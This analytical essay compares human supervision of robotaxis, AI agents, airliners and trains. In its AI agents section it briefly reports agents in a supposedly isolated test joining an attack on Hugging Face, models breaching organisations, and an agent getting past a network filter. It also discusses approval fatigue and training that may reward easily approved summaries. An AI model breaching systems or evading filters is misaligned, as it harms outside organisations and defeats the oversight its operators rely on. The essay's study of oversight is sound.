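The calculation so far uses averages, but requests don't arrive evenly. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (requests arrive independently and vary in length around an average of three minutes), a car waits about seven minutes on average when one person covers 140 cars. If ten people share 1,400 cars, each is just as busy, but the average wait falls to about 13 seconds because one of them is usually free. This is a good reason to send every question to a common pool, as Waymo does, and it gives large fleets an advantage over small ones.

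Sharing staff does not help when the same event causes many cars to request help at once. If 200 of the 1,400 cars send a request at the same time, each of the ten workers has 20 to handle, and the last cars wait 57 minutes. To answer all 200 immediately, the company would need 200 people on duty, or one for every seven cars.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across the city. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

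Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars still sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. These checks are almost no burden on an ordinary day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

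Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That's difficult if the system treats each car's request as a separate problem.

At a later city hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also delayed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews. At least three of its cars directly obstructed emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars. A staffing ratio omits this work because the company doesn't employ the people who do it.

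Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure". In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded that governments should regulate how companies use remote staff.

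Employing 200 people for a blackout that comes once in several years would make little sense. A company can instead let cars cross dark junctions without confirmation, which reduces the number of questions but gives up whatever safety the confirmation added. It can also run fewer cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if they are stretched. This works best when the company sees the trouble coming, since cars already carrying passengers have to finish their trips or find somewhere to stop.

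### What the law requires

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a United Nations treaty, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since July 2022, Article 34bis has treated this requirement as met while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with a member country's technical rules and its laws on how such vehicles operate, but only within that country's territory. Each member country can therefore set its own rules on whether a person must be present.

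In 2021, Germany passed a law that allows driverless cars in approved areas but requires a "technical supervisor", a person outside the vehicle who can switch it off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, and the law sets no fixed number of vehicles per person.

A German technical supervisor might do much the same daily work as a member of Waymo's remote staff. But if the software stopped needing help, an American company could dismiss its remote staff wherever state law allowed, while a German operator would still need a supervisor until parliament changed the law.

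Waymo will not test this soon. It announced its plans for Germany in August 2026 and would start by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

The United States is not a party to the convention, and no federal standard governs remote assistance, so the states make most of the decisions. California requires companies to train their remote staff, and its Department of Motor Vehicles reviews remote workers based in the state before adding them to a company's permit.

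The department can also withdraw permission. On 17 November 2026 it ordered Waymo off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then restricted freeway driving elsewhere in the country, in what it called a temporary measure (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). Approval covers particular roads and conditions, and a regulator can narrow it within a day, so a forecast that a company has removed the driver for good should allow for such setbacks.

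New York still requires a human driver in the car. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing a limited number of driverless taxis outside New York City, in places where companies could show local support. Groups representing drivers objected, and one warned that permission anywhere in the state would inevitably lead to expansion, according to amNewYork's *Hochul's self-driving for-hire AV pilot program draws anxiety from NYC groups, pols* (2026). Hochul withdrew the proposal in February because it lacked support in the legislature. In the city, Waymo had a permit to test eight cars with trained drivers until the end of March 2026, but local rules did not let it carry paying passengers.

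Critics of the New York plan also said there was too little evidence that driverless cars are safer. Better evidence could answer that objection, but it would not resolve the drivers' objection, because their jobs are at greater risk the better the cars become.

The dispute over trucks is similar. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks, with strong support from the Teamsters union. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Texas allowed driverless trucks, and Aurora began running them there in 2025. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, Paccar, although Texas law did not require it.

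Aurora's remote staff in Texas and Pennsylvania can't steer or brake a truck. If nobody answers a truck's request, it is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. Staff therefore don't need to answer quickly, as long as the truck has somewhere to pull off.

### AI agents

AI agents are programs, usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, such as writing and testing software. No equivalent of the Vienna Convention governs them. Where no special law covers the task, the company that deploys an agent or the person using it decides how much to supervise it.

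Most commonly, the agent asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In principle, this is stricter than anything Waymo does, because the agent can't take any of these actions until the user agrees.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that human supervision of AI agents often fails in practice. Users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. An agent also produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them properly. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

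The staffing calculation shows why fatigue is so hard to avoid. Suppose an agent asks for approval six times an hour, and each request takes five minutes to check properly. A person who is busy 70% of the time can then supervise 1.4 agents, or 28 if they spend only 15 seconds on each request.

Remote workers who help driverless cars can't rush their answers without consequences, because a stuck car stays stuck until somebody gives it a usable answer. With an AI agent, clicking "approve" gets the work moving again whether or not anyone has read the request. The number of agents per person can therefore rise twentyfold without the agents improving, and the company's records will still show a human approval for every action. So a high ratio of agents to staff may only mean that people have stopped checking, whereas a high ratio of cars to staff is some evidence that the cars are good.

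Many users skip the approvals altogether. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published usage data in February 2026 showing that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with long experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for beginners. Instead of approving each action, they seem to have let the agent work and stepped in when something looked wrong. This could be a sensible use of their attention, but the data can't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

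Agents still need people for longer work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This figure leaves out tasks that failed because nobody intervened or because the intervention didn't help. It is evidence against removing people from long tasks now, but weaker evidence about the future, because the share of tasks needing intervention will probably fall as agents improve. Robotaxi companies say this has happened with their cars.

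Mitchell and colleagues worry that supervisors' skills will fade in the meantime, as Bainbridge described. They also see a danger that was absent from the industrial plants she wrote about. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and may count an approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

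This feedback loop is a hypothesis that the paper does not measure. Much of the evidence for declining skill is also preliminary, including users' own reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. Users may also adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to read, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust. The first point is persuasive. The second is less so, because faster progress might also remove some of the errors that users have to catch.

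In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated security test joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their riskier work while they tightened monitoring and controls, and OpenAI paused more in September after another agent got past a network filter.

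For ordinary users, Mitchell and colleagues propose saving human attention for the decisions that need it. An agent could work freely within set limits until it finished a logical unit of work. Software would check whatever doesn't require judgement, and a person would then review the whole unit at once. In the example above, replacing six five-minute reviews each hour with a single 20-minute one would let one person carefully supervise two agents instead of 1.4, which is a modest gain. Actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, would still need approval beforehand because the review would come too late.

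They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. A company could then give each reviewer more agents only while reviewers keep catching the errors. Reviewers would spend some time on planted errors, and they warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance of their staff. But without such a test, a company would struggle to tell whether someone can supervise 28 agents or has stopped reading the requests.

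## Airliners: proving that a smaller crew is as safe

An airline that wants fewer pilots in the cockpit must first persuade a regulator, whereas a company that deploys an AI agent usually decides for itself how closely to supervise it. The usual test is an equivalent level of safety, which means the new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Cockpit crews have shrunk before, but it is harder to prove that shrinking them again would meet this test.

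### From five people to two

On long ocean flights in the 1940s, an airliner might have five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The radio operator sent and received Morse code, and airlines dropped the job once long-distance voice radio was good enough for pilots to handle communications themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position from the stars and from radio signals. In the 1960s and 1970s, Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which tracks position by measuring the aircraft's own movements, took over that work. The flight engineer managed the engines, fuel, electrics and hydraulics from a panel of dials. By the early 1980s, computers could monitor these systems and show the pilots any fault on a screen.

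American pilots fought hardest over the flight engineer. A 1948 rule required one on any airliner above 80,000 pounds, however easy it was to fly. In the 1960s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload, and approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 to fly with two pilots. Some airlines still flew the 737 with three people to satisfy their unions.

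When manufacturers proposed larger jets for two pilots, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) threatened a national stoppage. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in March 1981, and ALPA agreed to accept its verdict. In July the task force concluded that safety did not require a third crew member on the new jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767. Boeing then converted 767s that it had started building with three-person cockpits.

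The task force could compare accident records. Two-pilot jets had carried passengers since the 1960s, and their record was no worse than that of jets with three people in the cockpit. This evidence existed only because the FAA had already let smaller jets fly without a flight engineer. There is no comparable record for large airliners flown by one pilot.

### Two ways to use fewer pilots

European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet, and of any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. But one pilot may be alone briefly while the other uses the toilet or takes a "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two fly.

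Under extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone for much of the cruise while the other slept. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

Manufacturers argue that cruise is the quietest part of a flight, that the autopilot already does the flying, and that modern aircraft handle faults far better than older ones. If one pilot could fly alone during cruise, two pilots could take turns resting on routes that now need three or four. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific hoped to start doing this on the A350 in 2025, but that date has passed and the two-pilot rule remains.

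Airlines might not save money even if regulators allow smaller crews. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, write that airlines would benefit financially if regulators also extended the hours a two-pilot crew may work. They found no sign that regulators planned to do this, so they did not expect those benefits.

The pilots' unions oppose both ideas. In 2019, ALPA published a paper called *The Dangers of Single-Pilot Operations*. The unions' main argument is that a second pilot catches mistakes, shares the work in an emergency and takes over if the other falls ill. They also accuse the industry of putting profit first. The unions have jobs to protect, but most of their safety claims can be checked, and a European study set out to check several.

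### What the European study did

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned the study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre and published the final reports in June 2025. The researchers consulted pilots' unions, airlines and manufacturers. EASA kept the project out of conferences and asked the researchers not to use social media, according to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025).

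The researchers first described how two pilots handle about two dozen situations, such as a fuel leak, a sick passenger or an engine failure. They then asked what would change if one pilot were alone and the other asleep. Their evidence came from published research, interviews with industry, a survey of European pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. The experiments in an A320 simulator tested how tiredness, boredom and waking up affected crews, while those in an A350 simulator had crews deal with normal flights and failures. The solo period lasted 150 minutes, including the time the resting pilot needed to wake up and rejoin the flight.

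**Incapacitation.** A pilot who is confused or half asleep is harder to notice than one who collapses, and this "subtle" incapacitation seems to be much more common. In the survey, pilots reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or once or twice a year for someone who flies 800 hours annually. That figure is uncertain because it relies on memory and the survey did not define "subtle" incapacitation. It probably includes a lot of ordinary fatigue.

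In a two-pilot crew, each pilot can notice if the other is incapacitated. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated, with an average of a minute and a half. Any replacement for the second pilot would have to do about as well, and Rutten and colleagues found no device that could. Cameras may struggle with sunglasses and poor light, and software that looks for odd inputs has little data during cruise, when a pilot may have no reason to touch the controls. A flight attendant could check every 15 minutes, but would then discover the problem seven or eight minutes after it began, on average, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

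Sensors worn on the body might do better, but the researchers ruled out several kinds because pilots would find them too intrusive. So pilots have some influence over what can replace them.

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Earlier research suggests that the sleeping pilot can also be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. The simulated procedure required woken pilots to wait before getting involved, but most pilots in the A350 experiment found this hard to follow when something had gone wrong.

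A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person may have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. A pilot asleep on a long flight today faces the same danger, but two colleagues are awake at the controls.

**Cross-checking.** In the A350 simulator, a lone pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. One case can't establish how often this would happen, but it shows how a second pilot can help catch an error. Software could check some predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has entered a number correctly. The researchers found nothing that could check every decision, so a lone pilot would have to check some decisions without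 help.

Another difficulty was that the lone pilot would have to stay strapped in throughout, but healthy pilots use the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

### One pilot for the whole flight

The second report, *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), covers flights with only one pilot aboard. No experiments tested these flights directly. The report is based on published studies, the results for cruise and experience with small aircraft, many of which one pilot may legally fly.

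In American accident data from the 1980s, scheduled airlines had 51 cases of pilot incapacitation, and in all of them the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely. Charter flying and similar work had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. Those aircraft were smaller than airliners and had 1980s equipment, whereas some small aircraft can now land themselves if the pilot stops responding or a passenger presses a button.

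Rutten and colleagues conclude that an airliner with one pilot would need something close to full autonomy. If the pilot collapses just after take-off, the aircraft has to detect it almost immediately, keep climbing, choose an airport and land. A manufacturer would therefore have to prove most of the same things to remove one pilot as to remove both. The remaining pilot would mostly watch, and then have to make a difficult decision with little warning, a job Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to.

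Another option is a pilot on the ground who supports several flights and helps when needed. This resembles the remote help that Waymo gives its cars, except that an airliner can't stop and wait for an answer. The arrangement would also need a radio link that never fails and that nobody can hijack. If each flight had its own pilot on the ground, none would have to wait for help, but the saving from a smaller crew would disappear.

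Airlines can't use small single-pilot jets as proof that a smaller crew is as safe on an airliner. Regulators accept a higher risk in small aircraft, partly because fewer people are aboard, so an airliner carrying 300 would have to be safer than those jets.

### "Not shown to be as safe"

EASA concluded that, within the limits of the research, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two in today's cockpits. The researchers did not measure a higher accident rate, and no simulator study of this size could have measured one.

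Some results were reassuring. Crews who had just ended a solo period handled an engine fire as well as crews who had flown together throughout. But there were few crews, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The fire also started after the resting pilot had returned to the cockpit, whereas people worry most about an emergency while one pilot is alone there.

Existing devices are worse than a colleague at noticing that a pilot is incapacitated, and a lone pilot has no colleague to check decisions. It is not known whether these weaknesses would cause many extra accidents. They may not, because the autopilot would normally be flying and pilots are rarely completely incapacitated.

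The rules already require two pilots, so those who want fewer must prove that a smaller crew is as safe. This evidence is enough to keep the second pilot, though it would probably be too weak to justify a new ban on flying with one. Because the burden of proof is on those seeking change, secrecy also hurts the manufacturers' case. They told the researchers that new systems would detect pilot incapacitation and reduce the workload, but gave few details, so the researchers couldn't give them credit for those systems.

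The baseline could also change the answer. EASA's definition requires an equivalent *overall* level of safety, so an airline could offset a loss in one situation with a gain in another. For instance, if regular sleep made both pilots sharper for the landing, that might make up for a slower response in cruise. The researchers mostly judged each situation separately and concluded that some had no adequate replacement for the second pilot. This is stricter but reasonable here, since nobody has shown that the gain exists, and the study could not tell whether pilots would be better rested.

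EASA still has a rulemaking task whose stated purpose is a framework for flying with one pilot in cruise at least as safely as with today's crews, but it gives no timetable. Under its 2025 safety plan, EASA will first work on better cockpit technology for flights with two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only after that technology had proved beneficial in normal service.

Introducing new devices with two pilots aboard before reducing the crew is sensible, because the pilots can catch a device's mistakes while it builds up a record. That record can show whether a drowsiness detector works, but not how a pilot behaves after two hours alone. The new equipment may also make two-pilot flying safer. If regulators then treat the improved safety record as the baseline, manufacturers will have raised the standard they must meet for a smaller crew.

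### How a good record protects the crew

Suppose airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in every 5 million flights, and an airline wants to show from experience that a smaller crew is no less safe. If it flies *n* flights with the smaller crew without a fatal accident, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* per flight. It therefore needs 15 million flights without a fatal accident. With 100 long-haul aircraft each making two flights a day, that would take about 205 years.

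Even then, an arrangement exactly as safe as the old one would probably fail. It would average three fatal accidents over 15 million flights, with only a 5% chance of having none. An arrangement twice as safe would still have only a 22% chance of having none.

If the existing crew had a fatal accident every 50,000 flights, the airline would need 150,000 flights, or about two years, to show that a smaller crew was as safe. The better the existing crew's record, the longer this takes, even if the smaller crew is just as good. Regulators also accept engineering analysis, simulator tests and data on near misses, or they could never approve a new aircraft. But these methods depend on knowing what the person being removed does. Engineers can list the flight engineer's dials and build a computer to read them, but it is much harder to list everything one pilot might notice about another.

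Airlines can't collect flight data on smaller crews until the regulator permits such flights, and the regulator won't permit them without evidence that they are safe. In the 1980s the FAA tried to get around this by allowing some single-pilot flights before the data existed.

### The Citation exemptions

Cessna's Citations are business jets. The smaller models meet the standards for light aircraft, and one pilot can fly them if they have the right equipment. Some older, heavier models meet the stricter standards for transport aircraft and normally need two pilots. In 1984 the FAA exempted some of these from the two-pilot rule.

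*Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes the FAA's reasoning. Critics worried about safety in 1984, but the FAA replied that no data specifically showed single-pilot flights in the smaller Citations to be less safe than two-pilot flights in the larger ones. It also expected the exemption to save owners money and produce data for future rules. The lack of evidence of harm counted in favour of the smaller crew, the opposite of what happened to EASA's proposal.

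In September 2026 the FAA ended the policy. It had reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that, when flown by one pilot, the larger Citations had about twice the accident rate of the smaller ones. It therefore said the exemption no longer met the test of equivalent safety.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the FAA counted accidents per aircraft, not per hour flown. If the larger jets flew 400 hours a year and the smaller ones 200, the larger jets could have twice as many accidents per aircraft but the same rate per hour. The error could also go the other way. If the FAA divided by every jet of each type, including those that always had two pilots, its figure would understate the accident rate for jets flown by one pilot. The FAA says its assumptions about who was in the cockpit were conservative.

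Both groups in the comparison had one pilot, so the difference between them can't show what a second pilot adds. Many of the larger jets are old, and age, equipment or maintenance might explain some of the difference. The best comparison would be between the same models flown with one pilot and with two. AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, described a comparison with two-pilot flights, but the notice contains a different comparison. The exemption was meant partly to produce data, yet after forty years the published figures can settle very little. A trial needs to record hours and crew size from the start.

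The FAA had other grounds. It began a review in 2024 after learning that some organisations were offering training under exemptions that belonged to others. It found missing records, training in devices that the exemptions did not allow, and improper checks of pilots, some with falsified paperwork. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended because they had broken its conditions or not answered the FAA's questions.

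The design of the exemption made this more likely. The FAA gave it to training companies, which signed off pilots and then had no further role in their flights. A pilot might not know that the company's exemption had ended. One pilot received an improper check six months before a crash in May 2025 that killed all six people aboard. The investigation has not established the cause, so the crash is not yet evidence against flying alone.

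Owners' and pilots' groups asked for a 90-day pause. According to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*, they objected that the FAA had not released the accident data and was punishing people who had followed the rules. The first complaint is fair. But the FAA only had to prove that these flights no longer met the conditions for an exemption, not that they were dangerous. Evidence too weak to justify a new ban can be enough to end an exemption, particularly when the people relying on it have broken its terms.

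By late October the policy had not changed, but AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reports that Bedford was willing to consider letting owners modify the jets and seek approval for the modified design, with extra training for the pilots. Owners would still have to show equivalent safety, but the approval would be based on the aircraft's equipment instead of a training company's paperwork.

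## Railways: labour agreements, crew laws and old lines

Running a train without a driver is easier than running an airliner without pilots, because a train can usually stop when something goes wrong. Driverless trains have carried passengers since 1981. Yet most metro trains still have a person in the cab, including many that drive themselves. The person may be there because the line lacks the equipment to run without one, because a union contract requires it, or because a law does. The reason matters to a forecaster because some of these causes last much longer than others.

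### The grades of automation

Railways use a scale called the grade of automation (GoA) to describe who does what on a train. At GoA0, which covers most trams, the driver does everything by eye. The other grades are:

- **GoA1:** The driver starts, drives and stops the train and works the doors. Equipment applies the brakes if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal.
- **GoA2:** The train drives itself between stations. The driver closes the doors, presses a button to leave, watches the track and takes over if something fails.
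- **GoA3:** Nobody sits in the cab, but a member of staff travels on the train to help passengers and drive if necessary. London's Docklands Light Railway has worked this way since 1987.
- **GoA4:** The train needs no staff on board.

In Baum and Laux's terms, a GoA2 driver acts as a gate at each station, where the train waits for the driver to press a button, and as a switch while the train runs between stations. GoA4 takes staff off the train, but it is remote supervision rather than full removal, because controllers watch the line from a control room and other staff go out to trains that break down.

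London's Victoria line has run at GoA2 since its first section opened in 1968. The operator closes the doors and presses two start buttons, and the train accelerates and stops at the next station by itself. The Port Liner in Kobe, Japan, opened in 1981 with no staff on board, and Lille in northern France opened a driverless metro in 1983.

Better electronics only partly explain why Kobe and Lille have driverless trains and London's Victoria line does not. London replaced the line's trains and signalling between about 2009 and 2012, long after other cities had gone driverless, but the new trains still had cabs. The platforms had no doors to keep people off the track. The tunnels are also so narrow that passengers have to leave a stranded train through its ends and walk along the track, which is hard to organise without staff. Kobe and Lille had designed their lines for driverless trains from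 the start.

Driverless lines are still a minority. UITP, the international association for public transport, and the consultancy Roland Berger counted 1,686 km of driverless (GoA4) line in 2023, according to Rollingstock World. Full-size metros made up 56% of that, and lighter systems the rest. Driverless metros accounted for about 9% of the world's metro length. About 50 projects then under way would add 1,751 km by 2030, for a total of more than 3,400 km. If they finish on time, cities will open more driverless line in seven years than in the previous 42, though big rail projects often finish late.

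### Why new lines come first

To remove a metro driver, the owner has to replace everything the driver does. Keeping people off the track usually means installing doors along the platform edge. These are simple to include in a new station, but an old platform may be curved or too weak to carry them, and its trains may not all have doors in the same places.

Passengers also need a safe way out of a stopped train. Builders of a new tunnel can add a walkway beside the track, with cameras and intercoms so that controllers can direct people. Widening an old tunnel for a walkway is rarely affordable, so the operator must be able to get staff to the train quickly.

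Controllers must know where every train is and be able to diagnose and reset faults remotely. Older signalling often shows only which section of track a train occupies, and older trains need somebody in the cab to reset a switch. The owner of an existing line therefore has to replace or rebuild most of the system, largely in the few hours each night when no trains run. A new line avoids this work and has no drivers who might lose their jobs.

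Paris line 1, which opened in 1900, shows that even a busy old line can be converted to driverless trains. Its operator, RATP, had run the driverless line 14 since 1998. RATP ordered new signalling for line 1 in 2005, fitted platform doors at all 25 stations and ran the first driverless trains in November 2011. These shared the track with trains with drivers for about a year, until the last drivers left in December 2012. The conversion took about seven years and cost roughly €600 million, including new trains.

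RATP promised that no driver would lose a job. Some drivers moved to other lines and others trained as supervisors. The promise was easier to keep because Paris had more than a dozen other metro lines that needed drivers. A city that converted its only line would have had to find its drivers a different kind of work or pay them to leave.

Savings on drivers' wages would have repaid the investment slowly. If the line had 220 drivers who each cost €60,000 a year, removing them would save about €13 million a year, and recovering €600 million would take 45 years. If automation accounted for only a quarter of the cost, because RATP would have bought some of the equipment anyway, recovering that share would still take 11 years. RATP also wanted to run trains closer together and add services at short notice. Conversion also protected the line from strikes. When a strike over pensions closed most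 of the metro in December 2019, lines 1 and 14 kept running. This protection gives operators another reason to convert lines and drivers' unions another reason to resist.

### The American freight crew dispute

The mining company Rio Tinto has run freight trains with no one on board in Western Australia since 2018, on a private railway through a thinly populated area. In the United States, the argument is about whether a train needs a second crew member.

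US train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC versus Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a ruling on crew size by the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The engineer drives the train, and the conductor is in charge of the crew and the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew ran away and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people. The next month, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American safety regulator, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group could not agree on any recommendations.

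The FRA proposed a two-person crew rule in March 2016, but admitted it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more dangerous. In May 2019 it withdrew the proposal because it still had none, and declared that states could not set minimum crew sizes either. Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, overturned the withdrawal in 2021. It held that the missing data could not justify what was effectively a national policy of one-person crews. The FRA made a new proposal in 2022 and issued its two-person rule in April 2024.

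The evidence changed little over these years, but the burden of proof shifted. In 2019 the FRA would not require a second crew member unless somebody showed that one-person crews were less safe. Under the 2024 rule, a large railway that wants to drop the second person must show that one-person operation is "as safe or safer". A manufacturer that wants one pilot in a cockpit is in much the same position.

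The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) makes two people the default, with exceptions that depend mainly on the size of the railway and its cargo:

- Small and regional freight railways that had used one-person crews for at least two years may continue, even with hazardous cargo. They must notify the FRA, adopt certain safety procedures and fit an alerter, a device that sounds alarms and then stops the train if the engineer does nothing for too long.
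- The same railways may start new one-person services on similar terms if they do not carry the more dangerous kinds or quantities of hazardous material.
- The largest railways need special approval, as do smaller ones that want to start carrying those materials with one person. They must submit a risk assessment, which the FRA opens to public comment. It aims to decide within 120 days.
- Trains driven by remote control are exempt, as are some passenger and tourist trains.

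If only the engineer travels on the train, the FRA counts it as having a one-person crew, even if a conductor in a van comes when needed. A travelling conductor is the most obvious compromise, because one conductor could help several trains, much as a Waymo worker helps several cars, but the rule restricts this arrangement in the same way as removing the conductor.

### The safety evidence

The FRA identified one kind of accident that is more likely with a one-person crew, in which the engineer collapses and the train keeps moving. It acknowledged that this applies only if the locomotive has no device to stop the train. An alerter can do this, although a train moving at just under 20 mph might travel about two-thirds of a mile before the alerter reacted. EASA's researchers found nothing that deals with incapacitation as easily for pilots. The risk of an engineer collapsing is therefore a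 weak reason to require a conductor when the locomotive has an alerter.

The case for a conductor is stronger where someone has to leave the cab. A lone engineer cannot secure a train with hand brakes without breaking other safety rules. Someone may also need to separate the cars to let an ambulance through a blocked crossing. Some freight trains are nearly three miles long, so walking to the far end takes about an hour. One former engineer told the FRA about a child on the track who did not react to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time.

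The FRA also cited six research reports on the mental demands of the work and the value of a second person to catch errors. Positive Train Control brakes automatically to prevent collisions and derailments caused by speeding, but the FRA pointed out that it sometimes fails and does not perform eight of the conductor's safety tasks.

Its accident statistics are much less persuasive. Accidents caused by human error rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train miles between 2013 and 2022. But the large railways ran their main-line trains with at least two people, so most of these accidents probably happened with a second person on board. The increase might justify caution, but it can't show that one-person crews have more accidents.

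The railways' best argument was that the FRA could not name an accident that a second crew member would have prevented. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster, and the FRA wrote in 2019 that one-person crews might have helped to improve safety. But the railways also had no data showing that crew size makes no difference. Few American trains run with one person, and serious accidents are rare, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that one-person crews are safe.

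Public pressure for the rule grew before better data were available. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté* links the rule to a union campaign and greater scrutiny of the railways after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. That train had three people on board. The FRA received about 13,500 comments on its proposal, and more than 98.5% supported it, although people who write to a regulator are not a random sample of the public.

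On 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority held that a safety agency may act before there have been enough train crashes to produce statistics. It found that the FRA had reasonable grounds for judging two people safer than one, but did not decide whether they are. Judge Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA had not properly explained why it relied in 2024 on the same six reports it had found insufficient in 2019. In September, Curley (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360 that railway groups had asked the full court to rehear the case.

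### The missing wages

The FRA estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years. The estimate covers alerters, paperwork, risk assessments and the government's costs, but not the wages of a second crew member. The FRA reasoned that railways with two-person crews already pay those wages, and that a railway wanting a smaller crew can apply for approval.

Branch called this absurd. A railway that would otherwise use one-person crews must keep paying the second person while it waits for approval, and indefinitely if the FRA refuses. The FRA had also told the court that it expected two-person crews to remain the general rule. Its 2016 estimate had included labour and was as high as $27.7 million.

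The majority replied that labour made up only about $2 million of the 2016 figure once the FRA had allowed for exceptions, so leaving it out could not explain most of the fall. That is a good answer to the railways' claim about the two estimates, but it does not show that the missing wages are small, because the 2016 figure concerned a different rule. The FRA's $6.6 million comes to about $0.9 million a year, which would pay for nine conductors if each costs $100,000 a year. The missing cost would therefore exceed everything the FRA counted if the rule saved just ten conductors' jobs across the whole industry.

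Even if the large railways won in court, they could not remove their conductors at once, because labour agreements also set crew sizes. In 2014, conductors at BNSF, one of the largest railways, voted down a deal that would have let engineers work alone on some lines.

### New York's conductors

On most New York subway trains, an operator drives while a conductor works the doors and makes announcements. According to Dieterle's *Why Can't New York Get Rid of 2-Person Subway Crews?*, the Transport Workers Union's contract with the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) keeps these two-person crews in place. World Journal's *工會反對單人駕駛 推立法保障地鐵列車長職位* puts the cost of the city's roughly 3,600 conductors at about $400 million a year.

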